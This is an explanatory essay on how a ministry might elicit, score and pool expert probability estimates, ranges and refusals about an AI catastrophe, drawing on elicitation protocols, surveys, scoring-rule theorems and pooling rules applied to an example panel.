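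The third answer, "can't say", is also worth recording. Suppose the ministry's regulation breaks even at a probability of 1%, and expert I can't say whether the catastrophe is more likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100. The ministry then knows that the expert's evidence doesn't settle whether the regulation is worth its cost. If the expert also couldn't compare the catastrophe with nine heads in a row (0.2%) or four (6.25%), the expert's lower probability would be between 0.1% and 0.2%, and the upper one between 6.25% and 12.5%. Without those two answers, the ministry would know only that the expert's range lies within 0.1–12.5%, and it could be narrower.

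Comparisons suit the kind of expert Keynes described, who can rank some events by likelihood but has no numbers for them. A comparison can be converted into a number only if everyone agrees on the probability of the other event. LeCun's remark that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust doesn't set a numerical upper bound, because nobody knows what probability he gives to a nuclear holocaust. An official who used her own estimate of 2% for that event would be attributing her opinion to LeCun.

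Coins avoid that problem, but people may misjudge long runs of heads, so the ministry should print the odds beside each run. It should also include common and rare events, because rare events alone might lower the answers, as the lightning example seems to have done with the public.

An expert who thinks all such probabilities are guesses will notice that her answer to a coin comparison implies a probability. It would be sneaky to get a number from her this way after she had refused to give one. The ministry should explain beforehand how it will convert her answer into a probability, show her the result, and let her reject it.

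### Lower and upper bounds

G and H are willing to give the two ends of a range directly. A range suits someone like Hassabis, who objected that a single number would imply too much precision. Asking for a best guess first and then for a margin of error is the usual mistake, because people tend to stay too close to their guess.

The IDEA protocol, which grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, therefore asks for the bounds first. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend recruiting about 10 to 20 varied experts and holding a meeting to explain the process. The organisers should admit at this meeting that experts often dislike putting judgements into numbers. The acronym stands for four steps:

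1. **Investigate.** Experts clarify what the question means and research it. Each then privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order.
2. **Discuss.** Everyone sees the answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true answer high or low, without pushing for agreement.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
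4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

When the question is about a quantity, experts also say how confident they are that their range contains the true value. Hemming and colleagues describe a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, one expert's extremely high answer raised the mean to 10.16, while everyone else's best guess was 0.50 or lower. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. The discussion corrected what was probably a misunderstanding, though one example can't prove that the method works.

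The ministry would have to change the protocol slightly by making the best guess optional for experts who refuse to give one. It should also be careful with the word "plausible", which Hemming and colleagues chose partly to discourage uninformative answers of 0% and 100%. That is sensible for questions about starfish, but the word might lead an expert with a very wide credal set to narrow her range just to seem cooperative.

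One-off events raise a further difficulty, because nobody can check G's range against a later count, as they could with the starfish. For such events the protocol's developers use the bounds to improve the best guess, and don't treat them as probabilities in their own right. The ministry wants the bounds themselves, so it has to define them. It could ask G to imagine drawing a ball at random from 100, some of them red. G would then give the largest number of red balls at which the catastrophe still seems at least as likely as drawing a red one, and the smallest number at which it seems no more likely. G's answers would be 1 and 30.

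### People who give a number may also have a range

The ministry should let A to F give ranges too, because someone who is willing to give one number may still have an imprecise belief. *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2019) tested this in a national survey of Americans aged 50 and over. The survey asked people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. It then asked anyone who gave a number whether the number was exact or rounded, and let people who had rounded replace it with a more exact number or a range.

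Of the 1,255 respondents analysed, 46.5% ended up giving a range, including 6.5% who offered one without prompting. About 35% said their first number was exact, and another 14% replaced a rounded number with a more exact one. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. Very few people gave the uninformative range of 0–100%.

These were ordinary people thinking about their own health, so the percentages may not apply to AI experts. But more educated people were more likely to give a range, so people don't seem to give ranges only because they struggle with percentages.

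When people said "don't know", the survey's interviewer also asked whether they were uncertain about the chances or meant something else. The interviewer then asked those who were uncertain, "If you could give a range, what range would you give", and named the event. A ministry could ask an expert who refuses a number almost the same questions, and an expert who meant something else could explain what.

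### When "50%" means "don't know"

Some people who answer "50%" may in effect be refusing to give a probability. Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, often get surprisingly many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found in two studies that this excess disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options instead of writing in any number. They concluded that some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

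Giustinelli and colleagues found little sign of this in the dementia survey. Of the people who first answered 50%, 47.6% gave a range when offered the chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample, and their ranges were no wider than other people's. The two findings may be compatible, because 50% is a fairly reasonable answer about dementia but a very strange one about dying of breast cancer. Medical studies put the lifetime risk of dementia between 14% and 37%, depending on the group.

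An official can ask a follow-up question to help show whether Irving's 50%, or anyone's 10%, means "no idea". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, used such a question with 1,020 people, who estimated their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then said whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances.

### Asking about one policy at a time

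An expert who says the risk depends on what governments do should get a separate question for each policy. LEAP similarly made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Adding a condition can remove a lot of uncertainty. G's overall range of 1–30% is a thirtyfold spread, but the range if somebody builds superintelligent AI is 10–50%, a fivefold spread. The dementia survey also asked people how likely they were to buy long-term care insurance or enter a nursing home. Far fewer of them gave ranges when asked to imagine they already knew whether they would get dementia.

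A condition such as "superintelligent AI" needs as exact a definition as the catastrophe does. For example, a 2005 survey described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* asked experts whether the H5N1 bird flu virus would become an "efficient" transmitter between humans, and defined this as passing through at least two generations of human infection.

Even when a policy is well defined, experts may interpret a question about it differently. Suppose the ministry asks how likely a catastrophe is if countries sign a treaty. One expert may think the treaty would make AI safer, while another may think countries would sign only after a terrifying accident, so signing would suggest that things were going badly. To learn what the treaty would do, the ministry should ask both to imagine that countries sign it next month, with everything else as it is today.

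Two separate ranges can also hide the effect of a policy. Suppose an expert is certain that the treaty would halve the risk, but puts the risk without it anywhere from 4% to 40%. The expert would then give a range of 2–20% with the treaty. The treaty lowers the probability by between 2 and 20 percentage points, but an official who sees that the ranges overlap might conclude that it could be useless. The ministry should therefore also ask by what factor the policy would change the risk. Someone with Yudkowsky's objections to p(doom) might be able to answer only that question.

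The number of questions grows quickly, however. Four policies and three levels of AI capability make twelve combinations, and each combination needs two bounds, or 24 in all. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face interviews, so the ministry should probably ask only about policies it might adopt.

### A survey of climate tipping points

Climate scientists have answered most of these kinds of questions in a single survey, about events that are also unprecedented in modern times. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked about five possible changes:

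- a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the dieback of at least half of the Amazon rainforest
- a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions

Fifty-two experts took part between October 2005 and April 2006. They chose which events to comment on and could decline to give probabilities for any of them. Nine gave no probabilities at all. Of the 81 responses across the five events, 17 (21%) were refusals.

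The questionnaire separated experts who thought it inappropriate to ask for a probability from those who didn't think the event would be dangerous, and recorded both groups' reasons. Some in the first group said that the models were inconclusive or that the event was too far in the future. One expert in the second group said that even the fastest melting of Greenland would take 600 years, too slow to be dangerous.

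Those who continued answered questions about each event under three levels of global warming by 2200. They first said whether the event was more likely to be triggered than not. Then they crossed out any verbal labels, such as "likely", that didn't fit their beliefs. They gave lower and upper bounds on the event's probability only after these two steps, and Kriegler and colleagues asked them to make the bounds conservative. The software checked the answers for contradictions, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing everyone's results.

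A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%, and a few covered nearly all of it. But the answers were still informative. With one exception, every expert's bounds stayed the same or rose as the assumed warming increased. Under high warming, most experts put their lower bound above 10% for every event, and above 50% for Greenland and the Amazon.

Kriegler and colleagues then worked out a lower bound on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events, using the answers of the experts who knew most about each. They did this once with equal weights for everyone, and again with whatever weights gave the lowest result, from zero to double the equal weight:

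| Warming by 2200, compared with 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, least favourable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were useless because they were about 100% in every case but one. But a government could learn from the lower bounds that the risk under high warming was large, even though no expert had given a single best estimate. Lam and Majszak (2022) found that papers on tipping points still very often relied on this survey or its companion study.

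The survey has two weaknesses that a ministry using the same method would share. First, the combined figures leave out the experts who refused to give ranges. Some experts refused to assess the collapse of the Atlantic circulation because they considered it remote, and their ranges would probably have lowered the bounds for that event. Second, Kriegler and colleagues warn that scientists who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to take part.

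Lower bounds are also easily misread. *The odds of tipping* (2009), a press release from Kriegler's own institute, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reported that with 2–4°C of warming at least one element would tip "with a one in six chance". The survey had found that the chance was at least 16%, and at least 36% with equal weights.

The climate experts could also draw on physical models, measurements and records of past climates. AI experts have much less to draw on, so their ranges might well be wider, and a combined lower bound could easily be close to zero.

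### Whether asking creates the belief

An official who keeps asking five kinds of question could wear an expert down until she says something she doesn't believe. The dementia survey gives some grounds for this worry. Of the 442 people who gave a number and later a range, 31% gave a range that didn't contain their own number. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the first answer was hasty and the second was closer to what people thought. But some people may have had no settled belief and made up both answers.

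The interviewers' examples may have influenced the ranges people gave. The examples were "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", which are 20, 10 and 20 points wide. About 61% of the people who replaced a number with a range gave one exactly 10 or 20 points wide. That could be because people like round numbers, but a ministry would do better to give no examples, or very varied ones.

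Asking for the range first may help. In the survey, 78 people offered a range before the interviewer asked for a single number, and over 90% of them then chose a number inside it. But nobody assigned them to answer in that order, so they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Kriegler and colleagues worried that experts might give a tipping point some probability just because the questionnaire mentioned it. They therefore let experts combine a lower bound of zero with an upper bound above zero, to express both concern and doubt. Experts used a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases under low warming, 33% under medium warming and 10% under high warming. They evidently didn't feel obliged to give every event a minimum probability above zero, though the questionnaire could still have raised their upper bounds. An official should read such a zero as "too small to matter" rather than literally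 0%.

Forming a belief during an interview isn't always a problem. Most people have no belief about 17 × 24 until someone asks, but they can then work out that it's 408. An answer about AI is suspect if rewording the question would have changed it a lot, and the ministry can test for this. A week after G gives 1–30% for a catastrophe, the ministry can ask G for the chance that there won't be one. If G says about 70–99%, the two answers agree, but if G says 50–80%, at least one of them was improvised. Agreement doesn't prove that G's range is right, and G may just be remembering last week's answer, but a contradiction is a good reason not to use either answer.

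Every question should also include "I can't say" as an ordinary answer, and the expert should be able to withdraw anything she has said after seeing how the ministry plans to describe it. Without these protections, officials may do better to make their own assumption. If an analyst assumes 5% because the expert gave no number, and labels it as an assumption, readers will know that the analyst is responsible for it, but they would attribute a 5% extracted under pressure to the expert.

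### What to record when an expert still declines

J declines every version of the question. The ministry should record which versions J saw and when, because declining to give a percentage is very different from declining to give reasons, comparisons, bounds or conditional answers. It should also offer J a choice of explanations, as the climate survey did, including that the question is badly posed, that it is outside J's expertise, that J has a view but won't share it, and that J would rather not explain.

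The record shouldn't list J's range as 0–100%, because J might privately be sure that the risk is tiny. An analyst calculating Manski's bounds would still substitute 0% and 100% for J's missing answer, but those values describe the analyst's ignorance of J's opinion.

For Expert I, the file should contain the original comparisons as well as the range of 0.1–12.5%, so that a later analyst can see that the expert talked about coins and the ministry supplied the percentages. The panel still has ten members, of whom six gave a number, two gave a range, one gave comparisons and one declined to answer.

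## Scoring forecasts that are ranges

The ministry now has a range of 1–30% from G and one of 0.01–5% from H. It might wonder whether those ranges are honest, since an expert could widen a range to avoid being wrong or narrow it to seem knowledgeable. Statisticians can score single-number forecasts in a way that rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but this works much less well for ranges.

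### How a score can reward honesty

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed grading a weather forecast by the square of its error. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 10% earns a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81 if it rains and 0.1² = 0.01 if it stays dry. Expert E believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. These are the penalties E can expect from different answers:

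| E's answer | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

E does best by reporting honestly. The same is true whatever the forecaster believes, because someone who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², and the second term is zero only when r equals p. A scoring rule is proper if no answer has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Many sensible-looking rules aren't proper. For example, if the ministry used the error itself instead of its square, E would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.1 for saying 0%.

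The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty.

These results assume that the expert only wants to maximize their expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that squared-error payments are not proper for risk-averse people. Such a person can reduce their risk by moving their answer towards 50%, because an answer of 50% pays the same whatever happens.

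Experts may also care about what the ministry does with the answer. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 0.8%, wants the regulation, and knows that the ministry will act at 1%. Saying 1% adds only 0.002², or 0.000004, to the expected penalty. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proposes raising the threshold for acting until the added penalty for exaggerating equals the value of approval to an expert who believes the risk is exactly 1%. If approval is worth 0.0001 to the expert, the threshold should be 2%, because (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001. An expert who believes 0.8% then won't exaggerate, while one who believes 1.2% will say 2%. The ministry makes the right decision in both cases, although it gets a false number in the second. But the method needs a penalty large enough to matter, and an expert who thinks a regulation would save billions of lives won't be deterred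 by losing a fee.

Nobody could collect a fee for correctly forecasting human extinction. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it. They doubt that it helps much with AI, because the tournament's published medians now give everyone an obvious number to guess. It also suits experts who refuse to give probabilities badly, because it would reward G for guessing the panel's median of 3.5%, whatever G believed.

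### Wide ranges, narrow ranges and the midpoint

A single outcome can't show that G's 1–30% was wrong, but many forecasts can be checked together. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If G gave 1–30% for each of 200 events, G would pass if between 2 and 60 of them happened. A forecaster who always said 0–100% would pass whatever happened. The test makes no sense for a single event, because G's range would fail whether or not the event happened. Zero is below the lower limit of 0.01, and one is above the upper limit of 0.3.

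The ministry therefore needs a rule that takes width into account. It might average the Brier penalties for the two ends of the range, or it might be generous and use whichever end turned out closer. Here is what G could expect from three different answers:

| G's answer | Average of both ends, if it happens | Average of both ends, if it doesn't | Closer end, if it happens | Closer end, if it doesn't |
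|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30% | 0.735 | 0.045 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| 15.5% | 0.714 | 0.024 | 0.714 | 0.024 |
| 0–100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The averaging rule rewards false precision, because G would get a smaller penalty for reporting the midpoint, 15.5%, than for reporting the honest range, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Under the generous rule, G has an incentive to say nothing, since the vacuous range of 0% to 100% gets a perfect score.

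Instead of scoring the range, the ministry could ask G for one number under the ordinary Brier rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that a cautious expert, who judges each answer by its worst expected penalty, would say 50% if the range includes it and otherwise give the end of the range nearest to 50%. If they were cautious in this way, G would say 30% and H would say 5%. If an analyst added those numbers to the table, G would appear to be the most alarmed member of the panel, even though G chose 30% only to minimize the worst expected penalty.

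Schervish and colleagues also show that the score can recover the whole range if the expert lists every answer that is best under some probability in the credal set. G would list everything from 1% to 30%. But the ministry can score only one of those answers, so G must be willing to supply the rest without being rewarded.

### Why no ordinary score works

The failures of those two rules follow from a general result. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in "Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities" (2012) that no continuous, strictly proper rule can score lower and upper probabilities with a single real number. A rule is continuous if a tiny change in the range never makes the score jump.

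If penalties change without jumps as the reported range changes, they can't give every expert a reason to prefer their honest range to all others. Suppose each possible report is a dot on a graph, with the penalty if the catastrophe happens on one axis and the penalty if it doesn't on the other. If one dot has lower penalties on both axes than another, nobody would choose the second report. For every report to be the best one for somebody, the dots must therefore lie along a line that slopes downwards. Single probabilities fit on a line easily. But the two ends of a range can move separately, so ranges fill an area, and an area can't be mapped onto a line without jumps unless some different ranges land on the same dot. An expert who holds one of those ranges loses nothing by reporting another that shares its dot.

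Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, extended the theorem in order to challenge Joyce, who thinks both that beliefs should aim at accuracy and that thin evidence calls for imprecise credences. They show that these six assumptions can't all be true:

- **Imprecision:** a belief can be a set of probabilities.
- **Quantifiability:** a number measures how inaccurate a belief is.
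- **Extensionality:** that number depends only on the belief and on what happens.
- **Continuity:** similar ranges are similarly inaccurate.
- **Admissibility:** if one belief is at least as accurate as another whatever happens, anyone who considers the second rational must consider the first rational too.
- **Strict immodesty:** a rational person considers only their own belief rational, as far as accuracy is concerned.

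Giving up continuity hardly helps, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere, and allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Joyce would give up quantifiability and let an imprecise belief have an imprecise degree of accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would rather weaken strict immodesty, so that you must consider your own belief rational but may consider other beliefs rational too. This weaker requirement seems sensible for people, since someone who puts the chance of rain at 90% needn't think a neighbour irrational for saying 90.1%.

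It doesn't give the ministry a useful score, though. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add a few mild conditions, including one they call Savage's Omelet Law, after the saying that adding bad eggs can't improve an omelet. They prove that any remaining measure must treat each range as a single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, 0–100% gets the same score as exactly 50%. They admit that such a measure is useless to an experimenter trying to find out what people believe.

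Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar result from different assumptions. Suppose you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Joyce would have you adopt that whole range. Schoenfield assumes that accuracy runs from 0 to 1, that it changes smoothly for single probabilities, and that no coherent belief is beaten outright, meaning that no other belief is more accurate in one outcome and at least as accurate in the other. As a single probability for heads rises from 0% to 100%, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises from 0 to 1, so some probability must be exactly as accurate as the range in that outcome. The two must also be equally accurate if the coin lands tails, or one would beat the other outright. Because this single probability is as accurate as the range however the coin lands, an interest in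 accuracy alone can't require anyone to adopt the range.

Urbaniak replies that this holds only for an artificially narrow set of claims. Once people also have beliefs about how often such a coin lands heads, the person with a single probability can be less accurate. That is plausible for someone who says 50% and is confident of seeing about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, but a person can say 50% for the next toss and still be very unsure about the other 999. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that ranges do better under some measures of accuracy, but only when combined with particular decision rules.

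None of these theorems shows that G's range is mistaken or uninformative. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out that the usual argument for imprecise credences rests on the quality of the evidence, not accuracy. The main consequence for the ministry is that it can't use a score to make G honest. That matters less than it might seem, because governments rarely pay advisers by their scores, and most experts who agree to help probably aren't trying to deceive anyone.

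### Telling the expert how the ministry will use the range

Singh and colleagues argue that the impossibility arises because nobody has told the expert what the range is for. They begin with a very demanding definition of a proper score, under which an honest report must do at least as well as any other according to every probability in the expert's credal set. Only a constant score meets it. If an expert's honest report is 0–100%, it must do at least as well as "10%" according to a probability of exactly 10%, since the range includes that probability. But for another expert who believes exactly 10%, "10%" must do at least as well as "0–100%" according to the same probability. Both can be true only if the two reports tie, and the same argument applies to every other report.

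In their solution, the ministry first announces how it will turn a range into a decision, for instance by using the midpoint or by preparing for the worst case. The expert then reports a range, the ministry acts on it, and the expert gets a fixed fee plus a share of how well things turn out for the ministry. If the expert judges the options by the announced rule, honesty is always among the best answers, so the score is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because a dishonest answer can do equally well. If the ministry will use the midpoint, G could say 10–21% or exactly 15.5% and expect the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every announced rule that ranks one option above another whenever it is better under every probability in the set.

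To remove the ties, the ministry chooses the rule at random after the expert has answered, and announces beforehand only how it will make the draw. It might pick a random point in G's range, so that it sometimes acts on 1%, sometimes on 30%, and usually on something in between. Misstating either end would then make some of those decisions worse in G's own judgment. Singh and colleagues prove that the honest range is the only best answer if every point in the range has some chance of being drawn. In their simulation, an expert who believed 40–60% could report exactly 50% without loss when the ministry always used the midpoint, but not when it chose the point at random.

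The proof assumes that G values the options as the ministry does, so when the ministry draws the top of the range, G must also judge the result by the top of G's own range. If G judges every result by the 30% end instead, G's best report is 30%, despite the random draw. Each probability must also have its own best action. A ministry deciding only whether to adopt a regulation with a break-even probability of 1% would do the same thing for 2–30% as for 5–30%, so it couldn't reward G for reporting one range rather than the other.

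The scheme can't be used for an AI catastrophe because of those conditions and because the expert has to be paid after the outcome. Its first step is still worth copying, because an expert who knows whether officials will look at the top, middle or bottom of the range can at least object to the plan. But an expert who wants a particular decision also learns which end of the range to move to get it.

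*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), a machine learning paper, describes scores for credal sets as a recent line of work and proposes a procedure for finding out how much imprecision a user wants. Its examples use software that sorts pictures of clothing. A ministry could ask itself how much imprecision it wants before complaining that G's range is too wide.

### How many forecasts it takes to catch an exaggerator

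Scoring single-number forecasts also has a weakness, because it can take a huge number of forecasts to detect that someone exaggerates the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The accurate forecaster always reports the true probability. The exaggerator does the same except that he never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that the accurate forecaster had the better average score.

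Call the 1% floor ε. It affects only a share ε of the events. When an event's true probability p is below the floor, exaggerating it to ε adds (ε − p)² to the expected Brier penalty, or ε²/3 on average. Over all events, the accurate forecaster's advantage is therefore ε³/3, or about 0.0000003 per forecast. With the logarithmic score, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck changes the score for any one event by much more than the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically varies by √(0.1/N), which has to be much smaller than the lead. N must therefore be on the order of 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score. If ε is 0.01, that is a trillion events for the Brier score and a hundred million for the logarithmic score.

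The derivation is sound but leaves out the constants. Including them gives about two trillion forecasts for the Brier score and two billion for the logarithmic score, so the second figure is even higher than Narayanan and Kapoor say.

The most important assumption is that the two forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, because they score identically whenever the true probability is above 1%. The accurate forecaster then needs only about 80,000 events with the Brier score, or 110,000 with the logarithmic score. The forecasters disagree on only about 1% of these, so the whole difference in their scores comes from roughly a thousand rare events.

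Blatant exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor call systematic exaggeration of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong as a general claim.

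However, they are right in practice about AI catastrophe. Nobody has 300 independent events of this kind to check, and a forecaster who is good at predicting rare bankruptcies may have no special insight into extinction. This lack of comparable cases, which they also stress, is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic of scoring.

They also note that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimating a rare event far more than overestimating it. The penalty for giving a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance is tiny, while the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens is infinite. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should lean towards the high end. Suppose an expert gives equal weight to a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Under either score, her best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. That is the right number for calculating expected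 losses, but an official could easily think she has ruled out one in a million.

### What rounding throws away

Even so, the exact numbers in precise forecasts can carry useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into categories that match common verbal expressions, including ones recommended for intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

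Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that rounding discards the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events. The example panel suggests why. If a ministry puts every answer below 15% into a category called "very unlikely" and treats the category as 7.5%, it can no longer distinguish A's 0.1% from E's 10%. If A is right, rounding raises A's expected Brier penalty from 0.001 to about 0.0065. Rounding also hides which experts are above the break-even probability of 1%. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions of uncertainty, and a ministry that already has numbers from A to F would be foolish to replace them with verbal categories.

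The study is much weaker evidence for demanding that G give a number. Friedman and colleagues could measure the loss only because they knew whether each event had happened, and an average over hundreds of thousands of such forecasts is little help in judging one event that has no precedents. Most importantly, the study started with numbers that people had given and made them vaguer. If the ministry turns G's 1–30% into 15.5%, it does the opposite, adding precision that G never supplied.

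## Combining numbers, ranges and comparisons into one panel result

The ministry has six single numbers, ranges of 1–30% from G and 0.01–5% from H, a range of 0.1–12.5% that it worked out from I's comparisons with coin tosses, and nothing from J. The minister wants one answer. Statisticians have invented many rules for combining probabilities, but *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of the subject, concludes that no rule is universally accepted or best in every case. The choice matters a lot here, because one reasonable treatment of this panel gives 1–5% and another gives 0–100%.

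### Three averages of six numbers

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean. With weights, statisticians call it linear pooling:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is one expert's probability, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Giving experts A to F a weight of 1/6 each produces the 6.3% from the first round. The second common rule, the median, gives 3.5%.

The third common rule multiplies odds. The analyst turns each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

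pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For A to F, this geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* describes the general version for questions with more than two possible answers. For each answer, this version raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all the answers.

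Very small answers barely change the mean but greatly change the geometric mean of odds. If A said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points, while the geometric mean would drop from 2.3% to 1.1%. If F said 90% instead of 20%, the mean would nearly triple, to 17.9%, but the geometric mean would rise only to 4.0%.

An official who thinks one of the six is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean, because that is the chance of catastrophe given her beliefs. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that geometric pooling suits experts who all have the same information. Most AI experts have read the same public arguments, but those inside companies have also seen unreleased models, so the panel doesn't clearly fit either description.

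### Averaging ranges

None of these three results ever falls when an expert raises an answer. The lowest result that fits everybody's range therefore comes from pooling the lower ends, and the highest from pooling the upper ends. A to F contribute the same number to both. Leaving J aside for now, the lower ends of the other nine add up to 38.71% and the upper ends to 85.1%, so the mean is between 4.3% and 9.5%. The median is between 1% and 5%, and the geometric mean of odds between 0.8% and 4.1%. (Marchetti and Antonucci (2018), in *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks*, develop a version of geometric pooling for sets of probabilities.)

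It isn't obvious that a panel should average the ends of its experts' ranges. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, found the theoretical reason for doing so unclear, but Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, supplied one. They assume that the experts and the decision-maker want the same things, and that each judges an option by its worst expected result over a set of probabilities. They also require the decision-maker to respect the experts' unanimous judgements. This condition holds exactly when the decision-maker's own set consists of weighted averages, with one probability taken from each expert's set and the weights taken from some list of acceptable weights. If the list contains only equal weights, the decision-maker's range for the probability of a catastrophe runs from the mean of the experts' lower ends to the mean of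 their upper ends.

### The range that keeps every view

An official who isn't sure that the experts deserve equal weight can put more weightings on the list. Kriegler and colleagues, for instance, let each weight vary from zero to double the equal share. At the extreme, one expert can have all the weight. Here is what happens to the nine experts who gave the ministry something:

| Acceptable weights | Panel range |
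|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 4.3–9.5% |
| From zero to double the equal share | 0.3–16.7% |
| Any weights at all | 0.01–30% |

The last row is the smallest range that covers every expert's answer. The set of probabilities behind it contains every expert's probabilities and all the averages of them, and mathematicians call it the convex hull. An official can pool the answers by taking the lowest figure from any expert as their own lower limit. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes this as already prudent, and allows an official who distrusts a particular expert to subtract a further margin.

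H alone sets the bottom of this range and G the top. The other seven could give any answers between 0.01% and 30% without changing it. If a new member shared Yampolskiy's view that the probability is 99.99%, the range would become 0.01–99.99%, which is almost useless. The range for the median would only move from 1–5% to 1.5–7.5%.

### What to do with J

Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, represent an abstention by the statement that the probability is at least zero, which is true of everything. For J that means a range of 0–100%, the same values that give the worst-case bounds for a missing answer. It changes the results as follows:

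| Rule | J left out | J entered as 0–100% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.3–9.5% | 3.9–18.5% |
| Median | 1–5% | 0.75–7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8–4.1% | 0–100% |
| Smallest range covering everyone | 0.01–30% | 0–100% |

J's answer alone makes the geometric mean of odds unusable. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero, and a probability of 100% has infinite odds. Analysts often avoid this by replacing 0% and 100% with slightly less extreme values. Using 0.1% and 99.9% for J gives a panel result of 0.7–10.5%, while using 0.0001% and 99.9999% gives 0.3–18.9%, so the panel's upper limit depends on which replacement values the analyst chooses.

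Including J extends the range for the median below 1%, the regulation's break-even probability, when the whole range would otherwise be at or above it. A minister who relied on the median could therefore drop the regulation because the panel included an expert who had expressed no opinion about it.

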